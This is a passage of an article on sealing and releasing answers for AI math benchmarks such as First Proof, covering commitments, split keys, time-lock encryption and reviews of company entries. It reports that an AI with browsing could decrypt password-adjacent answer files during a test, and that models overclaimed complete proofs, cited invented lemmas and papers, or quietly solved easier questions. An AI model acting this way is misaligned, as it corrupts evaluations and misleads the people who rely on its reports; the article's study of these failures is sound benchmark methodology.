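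Modern methods make this harder, but several popular ones have a similar weakness. AES-GCM protects much of the traffic on the internet, and cryptographers have proved that it provides both privacy and integrity. Integrity here means that someone without the key cannot alter the encrypted file unnoticed. It does not protect against a dishonest organiser, who has the key and can prepare a second one.

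The method combines the message with a long stream of random-looking bits generated from the key and the nonce. It also calculates a 16-byte tag that the recipient's software checks before accepting the file. Decrypting the file with a second key would normally produce gibberish, and the tag would not match. But the tag is calculated from the file with fairly simple algebra, so someone who knows both keys can adjust a small part of the file until the same tag is right for both. To get two readable documents, the cheater makes some parts of the file readable under one key and other parts readable under the other, and puts the remaining gibberish where a document viewer will skip it.

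Cryptographers have studied this problem closely in recent years. *The Landscape of Committing Authenticated Encryption*, by Bellare, Hoang and Wu, aims for a ciphertext (the encrypted file) that commits to the key and possibly to every other input. *Context Discovery and Commitment Attacks*, by Menda, Len and colleagues, reports breaking CCM, EAX and SIV, three encryption methods for which it was previously unknown whether they committed to these inputs. Like AES-GCM, these methods were designed to keep outsiders out, so it is not very surprising that they do not constrain the person holding the key.

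A dishonest organiser would have to prepare both versions before publishing the file, so the trick cannot turn a proof that a company posts on the fourth day into the official answer. But two versions are enough to cover both possible answers to a true-or-false question. First Proof gives some protection because each answer comes with a proof, so the organiser would need a convincing proof of a false statement for one of the two versions. A test whose answers are single numbers or words doesn't have this protection.

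A simple remedy is for the organiser to publish a salted hash of the unencrypted answer with the encrypted file, and to store the salt inside that file. On the release date, readers decrypt the file to get the salt and the answer, recalculate the hash, and compare it with the published one. Only one answer will match, whichever key the organiser announces. A hash of the encrypted file is not enough, because the same file could decrypt to different answers under different keys.

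The alternative is an encryption method that commits to its key. Bellare and Hoang modified AES-GCM to commit to the key and all the other inputs without lengthening the encrypted file. Their method suits people who write encryption software better than it suits an organiser with a ZIP program, who can add a hash in a minute.

A salted hash can hide the answers and expose any later change to them, but readers can't recover the answers from it. If the organiser loses the file or decides not to publish it, readers can prove only that some answer existed. Encryption lets the organiser give readers the file in advance, so that they need only a short key to read it. The organiser has to decide who keeps that key until the release.

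### Proving the date

A commitment shows that the answer has not changed since the organiser published the commitment, so readers also need to know the publication date. Cryptographers have worked on dating files since at least 1991, when Haber and Stornetta published *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, which is on the *‘timelock crypto’ directory*'s reading list. Organisers today have three convenient ways to date a commitment.

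A preprint server, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, records the date of each version and keeps the old ones. An organiser who prints the 64-character hash in the paper with the questions gets a free, dated commitment, and readers only have to trust the server.

A trusted timestamp comes from a company that signs the hash together with the current time, so anyone can check the signature. ProofLedger gets these signatures from DigiCert, a firm that issues security certificates, and says they take seconds. DigiCert receives only the hash, not the file.

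The third option is a public ledger such as Bitcoin's, a record of transactions that thousands of computers share and nobody can realistically rewrite. ProofLedger also records its customers' hashes in Bitcoin's ledger, which takes about six hours. CommitProof uses Cardano's ledger, with one transaction per commitment. These details come from the companies themselves, but readers can verify the entries without the companies' help.

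ProofLedger acknowledges that a timestamp shows that a file existed, but not who submitted it. A more serious problem is that an organiser could timestamp one file that says "true" and another that says "false", then show only the one that suits them. Both timestamps would be genuine. To prevent this, the organiser has to announce a single commitment publicly, under their own name, before anyone attempts the questions.

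The preprint is therefore the best of the three for this purpose, because it ties one hash to the questions and to the organisers' names. A trusted timestamp or a ledger entry for the same hash is useful in case anyone doubts the preprint server. A code-hosting site is weaker evidence, because the owner of the files can usually rewrite the history of changes and choose the dates in it.

### One commitment or several

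The organiser can put all the answers in one file and publish one hash. This is easy to check, but the organiser cannot open the answer to one question without revealing the rest. That matters if a question proves faulty on the second day and the organiser wants to withdraw it and show what went wrong. With a separate salt, hash and key for each question, the organiser can open one answer and leave the others sealed. For ten questions, this means printing only ten lines of 64 characters.

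A hash tree (also known as a Merkle tree) lets the organiser publish one line for hundreds of questions. For eight answers with the salted hashes *c*₁ to *c*₈, the organiser joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four new hashes. Repeating this gives two hashes and then one, called the root. The organiser publishes only the root.

To open the third answer, the organiser publishes its text and salt, along with *c*₄, the hash of the pair *c*₁ and *c*₂, and the hash that covers answers five to eight. The reader calculates *c*₃ from the text and salt, then combines it with each of the three hashes in that order. If the result matches the published root, the answer was in the original set. The other seven answers stay hidden because each has its own salt. Doubling the number of questions adds only one hash to the proof, so a set the size of the corrected FrontierMath, which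 has 338 problems, would need at most nine.

Ledger services use the same construction to record thousands of customers' hashes in one transaction. It would be unnecessary for First Proof's ten questions. It would be more useful for a private collection, whose owner could publish a few sample questions and prove that they had been in the set from the start. Any change to an answer would also be visible, because it would change the root.

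Besides the answers and the authors' statements, the organiser can seal the list of rejected questions with the results of the AI trials. This prevents the organiser from changing the list after seeing how the test went.

### What file names and sizes give away

Encryption hides a file's contents but not its length. With AES-GCM, the encrypted version is always 16 bytes longer than the original, so an encrypted "yes" takes up 19 bytes and an encrypted "no" takes up 18. A solver can tell them apart without breaking the encryption.

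For longer answers, the size of the encrypted file can still give a vaguer hint. Several of First Proof's questions ask whether something is always true, and a counterexample can be much shorter than a proof. If one encrypted file is a fifth of the size of the others, a solver might start by looking for a counterexample. An AI system with this hint has a better starting point than one that has to work out for itself whether to look for a proof or a counterexample.

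File names can reveal answers, because an ordinary encrypted ZIP file usually shows the names, sizes and dates of the files inside it to anyone, even without the password. A file called `q7_counterexample.pdf` would reveal before the test began that question 7 has a counterexample.

Encrypting all the answers as a single file solves most of this, because solvers then see only the total length. An organiser who wants to open the answers separately should give the files neutral names and pad them to the same size, say one megabyte, before hashing and encrypting each one.

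### What First Proof and the Ramanujan Challenge published

First Proof's first round followed the general plan, but Abouzaid and colleagues name neither the file format nor the encryption algorithm, and they print no hash. Ordinary encrypted files don't unlock themselves at a set time, so somebody has to publish the key, though Scientific American's statement that the answers would "decrypt" at the deadline might suggest otherwise.

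After the release, Howlett linked to a PDF on Codeberg, a code-hosting site, containing the solutions and comments. The organisers added the same material to their preprint on 17 March. Anyone can read the answers, but checking that they are the ones from 5 February is harder. A reader who downloaded the encrypted file during the open period can decrypt that copy once the key is public and compare it with the published answers. Anyone who came later has to rely on such a reader, because the organisers controlled the website and could have replaced the file.

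The missing hash is a flaw in the method more than a reason to doubt the results. Swapping an answer would have required several well-known mathematicians to cooperate in rigging their own test, and the organisers openly admitted that the best AI answer to Kolda's question was better than hers. They could have fixed the flaw by adding one line with the hash to the preprint that contained the questions.

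The Ramanujan Challenge has the same weakness. *The Ramanujan Challenge For AI* (Ramanujan Machine Group, 2026) set ten problems, eight with proofs known to the organisers and two that were open. The known proofs were to "remain encrypted for a short initial period", with no mention of a format, an algorithm or a hash. The challenge page recorded a hash and a time for every submission but lists no hash of the organisers' own proofs, so the solvers were more firmly bound to their answers than the organisers were.

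Changing an answer would have mattered less here than in First Proof, because each problem states the formula to prove and so has no yes-or-no answer to swap. An organiser could still have replaced a faulty proof with a better one from a solver. Readers could have ruled that out if the page had included a hash.

### Answer files with the password beside them

Some benchmarks put their answers online in an encrypted file and print the password next to it. This is meant to keep readable answers away from programs that copy web pages for training data, and it probably does reduce accidental contamination. But anyone who wants the answers can still decrypt them. An AI system that can browse the web and run code may be able to find the file, read the password and decrypt the answers during a test.

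Such a file is only obscured, so it cannot serve as the sealed copy in a commit-then-reveal test. Until the release, the organiser has to keep the key off the internet entirely, including out of private folders on a code-hosting site, which a wrong setting could make public. After the release, the organiser can safely print the key beside the file, as KoreLogic did. An organiser who wants to keep the answers out of training data for a little longer could leave only the encrypted version online, although a single reader could undo this by posting a plain copy.

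## Setting the release date and making sure it is kept

An organiser must decide how long to keep the answers sealed and how to make sure they are released on time. In First Proof's first round, the organisers allowed eight days and were responsible for publishing the key themselves.

### How long the open period should last

The longer the wait before release, the more likely an answer is to leak. The eleven organisers of the first round knew the proofs, as did some of their co-authors, and any of them could have mentioned one to a colleague or left it in a shared folder. If the chance of a leak were half a percent per day, the total would be about 4% over eight days and 14% over thirty. The half percent is a guess, but at any low daily rate the risk grows almost in proportion to the number of days.

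A long period also gives human experts time to solve the questions and pass the work off as a machine's. A one-week limit makes this unlikely for a problem like Greene and McCoy's, which took them months, but does not prevent it for one like Sarkar's, which took hours. A period of a few hours would be too short for most people to take part.

Solvers can also improve their chances by buying more computing. If a system proves a certain lemma in 5% of its attempts, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one proof and a hundred give more than 99%, provided that the solver can recognise the correct one. A tight deadline is a poor way to limit this because it restricts small teams far more than large companies. A company with many machines can run the hundred attempts in parallel in an afternoon, while a team with a single subscription has to run them one after another.

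Small teams are also likely to start late. *Diary on the "First Proof" Competition* (Althofer and Wolz, 2026) describes two German retirees' work with several AI systems. Their first entry is from 10 February, five days after the questions came out and three days before the answers. They called their results "quick attempts" and found most of the answers not fully satisfying. Armstrong and colleagues, who believed that AI had solved two of the ten questions for them, concluded that one prompt is not enough. Going back and forth with a model takes days, especially for subscribers who run into usage limits.

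Solvers also need time to keep careful records. For a community experiment in June 2026, Abouzaid and colleagues asked participants for a complete transcript showing all human involvement and a record of the resources used, such as the number or cost of tokens (the word fragments by which companies bill for AI use). The organiser can allow more time by accepting transcripts a few days after the release, as long as solvers finalise their answers before it.

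The organisers of that experiment planned to publish two problems on 17 June, release their solutions one week later, and add several more problems in the following weeks. First Proof's *Second Batch Announcement* (2026) had promised solutions "after a few days", so the organisers extended this period before the experiment began. A team answering the questions one at a time would have had less than a day for each in the first round and three and a half days for each in June.

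The June plan is better for small teams and keeps no answer sealed for longer than the first round did. But its small batches run for weeks, during which companies release new models, so a better result on the later problems may come from a newer system.

Eight days is rather short for ten questions at once. The first round ran from a Thursday to the Friday of the following week, so it included only one weekend, when people with other jobs are free to take part. Moving the release to the Sunday would have given them a second weekend but added two days of risk. A week seems enough for two questions.

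### A promise by one key holder

The simplest way to keep the date is for one person to hold the key and promise to publish it on time. Shamir pointed out in *How to Share a Secret* (1979) that keeping a key in a single well-guarded place is the most secure option, but one computer failure or sudden death can make the key inaccessible. Making copies solves that problem but makes the key easier to steal.

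Losing the key does less harm in a commit-then-reveal test because the authors still have their proofs and readers can check them against the published hash. First Proof published no hash, so if its key had been lost, readers would have had no way to make this check.

A key holder who does not want to open the answers is harder to deal with. Suppose an author notices on the sixth day that a sealed proof is wrong. The organiser might be tempted to postpone the release while the author repairs it, and nobody holding the encrypted file could prevent this. First Proof's organisers had their reputations at stake and kept to their date. An organiser who is less well known, or who has a financial stake in the result, should not ask the public to rely on a promise to release the answers on time.

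### Splitting the key among several people

Shamir's remedy was to divide the key into *n* pieces, called shares, so that any *k* shares are enough to rebuild it but *k* − 1 reveal nothing about it. His paper opens with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock a cabinet so that any six of them can open it but no five can. They would need 462 ordinary locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys, whereas with Shamir's method each carries one number.

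In a 3-of-5 example with small numbers, the key is 11. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 17, a prime number larger than both the key and the number of holders.

1. The organiser chooses two random numbers, say 3 and 5, and forms the expression *q*(*x*) = 11 + 3*x* + 5*x*². The key is its value at *x* = 0.
2. Holder 1 gets *q*(1), holder 2 gets *q*(2), and so on. The five shares are 2, 3, 14, 1 and 15.
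3. The organiser destroys the random numbers.
4. On the release date, suppose that holders 2 and 5 are unreachable. Only one expression of this form passes through the other three shares, and a standard formula gives its value at zero as 2 × (share 1) − 2 × (share 3) + (share 4). This is 4 − 28 + 1 = −23, and adding 17 twice gives 11.

Two dishonest holders learn nothing about the key by combining their shares. For holders 1 and 2, the same method gives the key as the third share minus 3. The third share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 16, so the key is too. A real key has at least 128 bits and needs a correspondingly larger prime, but the steps are the same.

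Shamir recommended *n* = 2*k* − 1, which makes the scheme equally resistant to loss and theft. With 3-of-5, the scheme tolerates two lost shares and two leaked ones. The table compares several arrangements, assuming that each holder has a 5% chance of losing their part and a 5% chance of leaking it, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Chance that nobody can rebuild the key | Chance that an outsider can open the answers early |
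|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 5% |
| Three holders with a full copy each | 0.01% | 14% |
| Three shares, all needed | 14% | 0.01% |
| Three shares, any two needed | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Five shares, any three needed | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Professional cryptographers have made the mistake of requiring every share of a key. The International Association for Cryptologic Research split the key for its 2025 election among three trustees and needed all three parts to count the votes. Schneier reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that the trustee Moti Yung lost his part and the association had to cancel the result. It reran the vote from 21 November to 20 December. Turner, writing for the technology news site DIGIT, reports that the association then switched to requiring any two of three trustees and promised clearer written procedures.

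The figures in the table are valid only if the holders are independent. Five members of the same department might all agree to a delay. At least three of the five should therefore come from outside the organising team, and none should work for an entrant. On the release date, each holder posts their share publicly, and any reader can combine the first three posted. The organiser can publish a hash of every share at the start so that readers can spot a wrong one.

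Splitting the key to the official file among several holders is a good way to prevent an organiser from delaying the release, provided that the organiser has no way of interfering with the holders. It cannot prevent an early disclosure, because anyone who wrote a proof can reveal it without the key.

### A puzzle that takes time to solve

Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, proposed a lock that needs no key holder. The key is the result of a long chain of squarings that takes a computer a certain amount of time. Adding more computers doesn't help, because each squaring starts from the result of the one before.

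In a toy version, the organiser picks two secret prime numbers, 7 and 11, and publishes their product, 77. The solver starts from 2 and, ten times in a row, squares the number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 77. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. If the key is 40, the organiser adds the final 16 to it and publishes 56. Anyone who has done the squarings can subtract 16 from 56 to get the key.

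The organiser can skip the squarings by using the two primes. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The organiser calculates (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 and replaces the exponent 1,024 with its remainder after division by 60, which is 4. The answer is then 2⁴ = 16. In a real puzzle the primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody else can work them out from the product, and the results don't start repeating after a few steps. The organiser chooses the number of squarings by multiplying the desired delay in seconds by the number the solver's computer can do per second.

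It is hard to predict how long a time-lock puzzle will take to solve. In 1999 Rivest published one requiring about 80 trillion squarings, which he expected to last some 35 years. MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* reports that Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved it in 2019, fifteen years early, after three and a half years of computing on a chip found in ordinary PCs. A second team, led by Simon Peffers, was about to finish after only two months, using a new squaring algorithm on special hardware. Rivest said that the computing resources needed for a single squaring had fallen by much more than he predicted. The same year he issued a new puzzle that he expects to take at least 15 years.

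For a test of AI systems, the difference in speed between Fabrot and Peffers matters more than the bad forecast. Both worked on the same puzzle in the same year, and the Peffers team was about twenty times faster. If an organiser had designed a puzzle to last eight days on Fabrot's computer, the Peffers team could have solved it in about nine hours and secretly read the answers while everyone else was still waiting. Some entrants in such a test are among the world's richest buyers of computing hardware.

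Rivest and colleagues noted that they could control the solving time only approximately, and that it starts only when somebody begins computing. They preferred trusted agents where precise timing is essential. A puzzle could still let readers recover the answers if the organiser disappears. But a puzzle that lasts eight days on hardware as fast as the Peffers team's would take an ordinary PC more than five months, so most readers would get the answers very late.

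### Encrypting to a future random value

The trusted agents in the 1996 paper were people or devices that would publish a previously secret value at regular intervals, such as every hour. Anyone could ask an agent to encrypt something with a value it had not yet published. The League of Entropy, a group that in 2023 consisted of 18 organisations running 21 computers, now provides a similar public service, publishing a random value every few seconds with software called drand. Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler (2023) showed in *tlock* how to use those values as decryption keys.

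The network's members hold shares of a secret key, much as in the 3-of-5 example, and more than half of them must cooperate to use it. They number the time intervals and jointly sign each number when its interval arrives. Nobody can produce the signature earlier without enough shares. An organiser can encrypt a file to any future number using only the network's public key, and the signature on that number later decrypts the file. The members don't need to know that the file exists.

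The release time determines the number of the drand signature to which the file must be encrypted. drand's *quicknet is live* (2023) gives the network's start as 23 August 2023 at 15:09:27 UTC and the interval between signatures as three seconds. First Proof's deadline, 11:59 pm Pacific Time on 13 February 2026, came 78,252,573 seconds after that start. Dividing by three and counting the first signature as number 1 gives 26,084,192. Anyone could have opened a file encrypted to that number within seconds of the deadline, whatever the organisers did.

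An attack on the service can still open the file early or delay its opening. The drand *Security Model* explains that an attacker who controls enough computers can calculate every future value, and one who takes enough of them offline can halt the service for as long as the attack lasts. With 21 computers and a threshold of 11, either attack would have to affect 11 of them.

Software faults can make the threshold meaningless. *drand v2.0 security post-mortem* (McClurg, 2025) describes a fault in a version released in June 2024 that let one member's computer issue commands on behalf of the others. A rogue member could have used it to expel the rest step by step, lower the threshold until their own machines met it, and recover the whole secret key. Reviewers had read all of the new version's roughly 70,000 lines and missed the fault. A member reported it on 18 February 2025, and the developers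 issued a corrected version the next day. McClurg is confident that nobody exploited it on any major installation, because the expulsions would have been obvious.

The service can also close. In July 2023, *fastnet is being sunset, long live quicknet* (Romailler, 2023) announced the end of a network that the League had launched four months earlier, because its signatures did not comply with a technical standard. The members planned to delete their shares, so any file encrypted to a date after the shutdown would have stayed locked forever. Anyone can use the service without registering, so the developers could not warn the people affected. They first set the shutdown for December 2023, and drand later gave users until 31 October 2024 to move.

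For a test lasting a week or two, these risks are small, and an organiser can reduce them further by keeping a copy of the key to publish if the service halts. The copy adds little risk of an early leak, because the authors already know the answers. This combination seems the best of the four arrangements for a short test, and it prevents the organiser from delaying the release. For answers that must stay sealed for years, a split key is safer than a service that may no longer exist on the release date.

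Time-lock encryption prevents an organiser from postponing the release even for a good reason, such as extending the open period after a website failure. The organiser still has to publish a salted hash, as with any encrypted file.

### When a later event supplies the answer

Some tests need no encryption key because the answers are still unknown or unpublished when the questions come out. The oldest large example is CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994 to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose shapes they are about to determine or have not yet published. Entrants receive only each protein's chemical sequence and submit their predictions, which assessors later compare with the laboratories' results. Automatic systems usually get three days for a protein and human teams about three weeks. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold became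 famous through the 2020 contest, and few people disputed the result, because entrants could not have looked up the shapes.

Some of the laboratories already know their protein's shape when the contest starts, so they are like a key holder who has promised to stay silent. The organisers have to drop a protein if its laboratory publishes early or the experiment fails.

The K Prize, a programming contest on the competition website Kaggle, avoided even that dependence. Entrants had to submit their complete systems by 12 March 2025, and the organisers then built the test from software faults reported on the code-hosting site GitHub after that date. The best entry solved 7.5% of the tasks, when leading systems scored around 75% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of the same kind of task. Contamination may explain part of the difference, but the two figures are not a fair comparison because the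 contest also restricted entrants to openly available models and limited hardware.

Handing in the system before the test exists is essential. A benchmark that only uses recent material gives weaker protection. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, RealMath collects mathematical questions from papers that appeared after a model's training data ends. The model cannot have memorised the answers, but they are already public, so a system with web access could find them.

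Organisers can use this method only where answers appear without their help, more or less on schedule, as with software faults, protein shapes, election results and market prices. New proofs of chosen lemmas do not appear this way, so a test like First Proof needs someone to find the answer first and keep it secret.

### What to announce beforehand

The rules for handling problems belong in the announcement, next to the questions, because an organiser who makes them up after something has gone wrong will look biased whatever they decide.

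- **The exact time, with a time zone.** First Proof's preprint gave only the date, 13 February. That date begins in Tokyo 41 hours before it ends in California. The precise deadline, 11:59 pm Pacific, was 8:59 on Saturday morning in Berlin. Giving the time in UTC as well prevents mistakes.
- **The place of release.** The key is a short string, so the organiser can post it in several places in case one website fails. A forged key does no harm, since it will not open the file.
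- **Who holds the key.** Readers should know the names of the holders and how many of them it takes to open the answers. If the organiser uses a time-lock service, the announcement should give the network and the number of the round.
- **What happens after an early leak.** A sensible rule is to open the affected question for everyone at once, announce the time of the leak, and count only answers that solvers had fixed before it. The other questions can continue if each has its own key.
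- **What happens if the key is lost.** The organiser should promise to publish the original files and their salts by a stated hour, so that readers can check them against the hashes.
- **Whether the date can move.** An organiser who can extend the period at will could wait until a favoured entrant succeeds. It is better to allow an extension only for causes named in advance, such as a website failure of more than a day, and to fix its length.
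- **Whether the answers come out together.** Releasing them all at once is simplest and suits questions on related subjects, where one answer may give away part of another. If the questions are unrelated, the organiser can release the answers in batches, as in the plan for June 2026. A wrong answer in the first batch then serves as a warning to recheck the rest before their turn comes.

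## Running experiments before the answers are released

While the answers are encrypted, solvers cannot compare a proof with the official one or keep adjusting an AI system until the two agree. This is therefore the only time when outsiders can run a clean experiment on the questions. Many teams can do this at once with different models, prompts and harnesses (programs that call models repeatedly, check their work and assemble an answer). Abouzaid and colleagues hoped to learn from these experiments which prompts worked, what form an answer should take, how to grade it, and whether they had missed any contamination.

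Teams that fail have little reason to report it, so the proofs posted online give too favourable a picture. First Proof's first round was open to anyone, and the organisers enforced no rules for taking part. They could have asked solvers to fill in a short form before starting, with their names, the systems they planned to use and a budget. Readers would then know roughly how many attempts lay behind the successes.

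### What a credible entry records

Anyone can post a proof and claim that an AI system wrote it. To convince a stranger, a solver has to show when they finished the work, everything that people and machines wrote during it, each point where a person stepped in, how many attempts they made, and what those attempts cost.

Solvers must finish before the release, which they can prove by publishing a hash of their answer beforehand. The transcript should be the raw record, including abandoned runs, the exact model version and whether the model could search the web. An edited transcript is much weaker evidence, because the edits may have removed a hint that led to the solution. The number of attempts matters because a system that succeeds once in fifty tries is much less useful than one that succeeds every time. The reported cost should include staff time as well as computing, since a week of a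 mathematician's time costs more than most AI subscriptions.

A log for one question might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Time (UTC) | Event | What a person contributed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 Feb, 09:10 | Attempt 1 starts, with the question pasted in unchanged | Nothing |
| 7 Feb, 11:45 | A script sends the proof to another model, which reports a gap | Nothing |
| 7 Feb, 13:00 | A team member writes "Lemma 3 is false" | The location of an error |
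| 8 Feb, 10:20 | A team member reads attempt 2 and stops it | A judgement that the approach was hopeless |
| 8 Feb, 17:30 | The team publishes attempt 4 out of 5 | A choice between proofs |

*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) quotes the rule from First Proof's website that an AI system had to produce its proof "in an autonomous way", without human input for "any mathematical idea or content" or human help in finding the core of the problem. The message about Lemma 3 plainly breaks this rule. The last two entries are harder to classify, because nobody told the system anything, but a person's mathematical judgement still affected the result.

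A useful test is whether the team could have written the message before seeing the question. "Check your proof again" passes, since a script could send it after every answer. But if a team member sends it only after spotting a mistake, the system can infer that there is a mistake. The log therefore has to record whether the team sent such messages after every answer or only when someone chose to.

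### One prompt and no follow-up

The organisers made the first attempts themselves on 4 and 5 February, when they gave the questions to Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro using two versions of a prompt. Both versions asked for a rigorous and complete answer, written to the standards of the mathematical literature, and one also told the system not to search the web. Abouzaid and colleagues chose not to reply to the answers or repeat the queries, so their results show what a mathematician gets from a single request. They expected that they could have got better answers by continuing the conversation.

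According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, Howlett's report from the day of the release, the systems produced confident proofs for all ten questions, but only those for questions 9 and 10 were correct. As mentioned earlier, a nearly identical proof of the ninth already existed, and the main idea for the tenth was in an older paper. The systems were not always confident. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro replied that it could not answer question 6 and offered a correct but much weaker result instead.

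The authors' comments on the failures are more informative than the score. Some answers solved an easier question than the one asked. Question 2 asks for one function that works for every member of a large family, and some attempts used a different function for each member, which turns the question into a well-known one. The systems' output disclosed this in some cases but not all. On question 3, a common response replaced Williams's polynomials with related ones, for which she and two colleagues had already published the answer.

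Other answers had a sensible plan but failed at the hardest point. Question 8 is about smoothing a surface made of flat pieces. The two best answers smoothed it correctly near each corner, with essentially the same argument as the human proof, but went wrong when joining these local smoothings. Abouzaid could tell there had to be a gap before he found it, because the answers did not discuss whether the choices at the corners and along the edges were compatible. He thought a lot of extra calculation could fix the errors.

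The answers to question 7 could not be repaired. They relied on a false lemma, which Shmuel Weinberger refuted by noting that shifting the number line along itself moves every point. He also cited a published construction showing that no proof using only the same general properties can work. On question 5, some runs cited lemmas that do not exist, and one run attributed the result to a paper it had made up.

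Of the two prompts, the one that discouraged web search produced the best answer to question 9 and the only attempt at the general case of question 4. This may mean that searching distracts the systems, but with one run for each combination of system and prompt, it could easily be chance. Other teams could have tested this during the open period by running each version twenty times.

### A model still in training

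OpenAI spent the whole week on the questions. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the OpenAI researcher James R. Lee recalls that the company was training a model to reason more rigorously over many hours, and that First Proof looked like the perfect testbed. He tried the model over the weekend, and it solved questions 9 and 10. OpenAI estimates that it solved at least three more as training continued, including question 6 and, two days later, question 4.

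The total therefore adds up the successes of several versions of the system. The version that solved question 4 had more training than the one that solved question 9. A reader cannot tell from the total how many questions any one version could solve.

OpenAI says it ran the model with "limited human supervision". Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. After hearing from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They also passed text between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style. For some questions, they published whichever of a few attempts people judged best.

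Formatting is harmless, and a request to spell out a step may be too. The suggestions about strategy are more serious, because judging which strategies look promising is a large part of a mathematician's job. The host of the blog that published Kolda's essay on the first round called this kind of input "strictly against the rules of the project".

OpenAI revised its claim within a week. On 14 February, just after the release, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that six of the ten proofs had a high chance of being correct. Scientific American reported the same day that mathematicians had already pointed to possible gaps in at least one of the six. On 20 February OpenAI withdrew question 2, citing the official commentary and analysis by other mathematicians, and named questions 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 as the ones it still thought were likely correct. The Sociable (2026) wrongly reported the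 change as a rise from five to six. A dated list of corrections at the top of the entry would prevent this kind of error.

OpenAI described the week as "a fast sprint" and said its process was less clean than it would like in a properly controlled evaluation. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* reports that the researchers did not keep clear records of the transcripts. OpenAI later added an appendix to its proofs with prompt patterns and examples that aim to simulate what the staff had typed, but a simulation written afterwards cannot show whether the model needed a particular hint.

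The appendix also describes a fully automatic procedure. *DeepMind and OpenAI autonomously tackle First Proof*, a blog post that is largely a chatbot's commentary, quotes OpenAI as saying that for the published proofs "we orchestrated the model work manually". OpenAI expected the automatic procedure to do about as well, but tried it only after the deadline and, according to The Stack, on only one of the proofs. The official answers were public by then, so even success on every proof would have been weaker evidence than the same run a week earlier.

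Lee was especially pleased about questions 4 and 6 because they came from "fields familiar to many of us". They are also the two questions that OpenAI claimed to have solved and that Google DeepMind's system, which worked without human help, left unanswered. OpenAI's staff may have steered the model better in fields they knew, or been better at recognising a correct proof. The model may also have been stronger on these topics. A full transcript would have helped to separate these explanations. OpenAI remarks that an academic department with the right specialists could conceivably solve many of the questions in a week, which is a good reason to ask a company with such specialists for detailed records.

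### No human input, but a human choice

Google DeepMind's entry used Aletheia, an AI agent for mathematical research in which one part writes proofs and another checks them. Feng and colleagues pasted the questions in unchanged and never asked the system for clarification. They ran the agent on two versions of Google's Gemini model, which they call A and B, then used a fixed prompt to have Gemini 3 Deep Think review every answer as a journal reviewer would. It labelled each proof correct, fixable or wrong, and rewrote the fixable ones. This step discarded an answer to question 3 and produced revised answers to questions 5 and 7.

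Neither version answered questions 1, 3, 4 or 6. This is more useful than the wrong proofs that systems offered for most of the questions in the organisers' trials. Feng and colleagues built Aletheia to give no answer when unsure, because they suspect that many mathematicians would prefer fewer, more reliable answers.

Both versions answered the remaining six. For each question, Feng and colleagues asked at least two academic mathematicians, some of them partly affiliated with Google, and counted a proof as correct if a journal could publish it after minor revisions. Version A answered four correctly (questions 2, 5, 9 and 10) and Version B five (questions 2, 7, 8, 9 and 10), though the experts disagreed about question 8. The headline figure of six counts the better answer to each question, which Feng and colleagues say they chose using their own expertise.

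On question 8, five of seven experts accepted version B's proof, and none claimed to have found an error. The two who rejected it thought it lacked detail at the step where the smoothing at the corners has to extend along the edges. The systems in the organisers' trials had failed at the same step. Version A's failed answer to question 7 also contained a mistake that Weinberger had described in his comments, which was to assume that a rule about counting in finite shapes also holds for infinite ones.

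The team's first verdicts were unreliable. Shortly before the deadline, Feng and colleagues e-mailed their proofs to the organisers with their own assessment of each. Of the nine answers from versions A and B that they had judged by then, they later changed their minds about three:

- They had marked version B's answer to question 7 as probably incorrect, because it appeared late and they had little expertise on the topic. On closer reading it was correct.
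- Three out of three experts had accepted version A's answer to question 8 after a quick look. It turned out to be too sketchy.
- They had marked version A's answer to question 10 as incorrect because of a misunderstanding with one of the experts. It was correct, and better than version B's.

So at the deadline the team vouched for its answers to five questions. It also had a sixth proof, but nobody at DeepMind knew that it was right. The two answers to question 7 have since been used to test automated proof checking. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) treats version A's answer as invalid and version B's as valid, and calls the error in A's "highly concealed". An automated checker given the flawed argument ten times rejected it nine times and accepted it once.

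Aletheia's cost is harder to judge. Feng and colleagues report the computing for each question as a multiple of what they had spent on an earlier problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Every question took more, and question 7, which had appeared as an open problem in a 2023 book by Weinberger, took about ten times more than anything they had seen before. They also stopped a third, more expensive variant after it had answered two questions. Without a figure in dollars or tokens, other teams cannot work out whether they could afford to repeat the experiment.

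Two of the researchers also tried question 10 by hand on the public version of Gemini 3 Deep Think. They generated several answers, picked the two strongest and asked the model to combine them. The combined answer was as efficient as version A's and took far less computing to produce. Because expert judgement replaced much of the computing, an entry that leaves out the human choices can make a system appear to need far less computing than it would without them.

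### Going back and forth

In their attempt, Scott Armstrong, Julia Kempe and Rémi Munos prompted the model frequently, mostly with two kinds of message. When the model was stuck, they asked it to think of new strategies and assign several agents (copies of the model working on separate tasks) to them. When it claimed to have a proof, they told it to look ruthlessly for gaps. They often needed the second message because the model kept claiming that the proof was complete.

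Their main lesson was to have different models check each other. One model took a proof apart and rewrote every statement and inference, and another examined the rewritten version. Models could find errors in proofs of results that they could not prove themselves, which is encouraging for solvers. But the checks were fallible, and the later revisions at DeepMind suggest that checks by human experts are too.

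After the team told the model to run as many agents at once as it liked, it kept launching new ones for hours until they forced the program to stop. Some systems produced 60 pages of text in a round, so the team recommends asking for the shortest version of the argument early and often. Copying and pasting between models took so much of their time that they found it worth automating.

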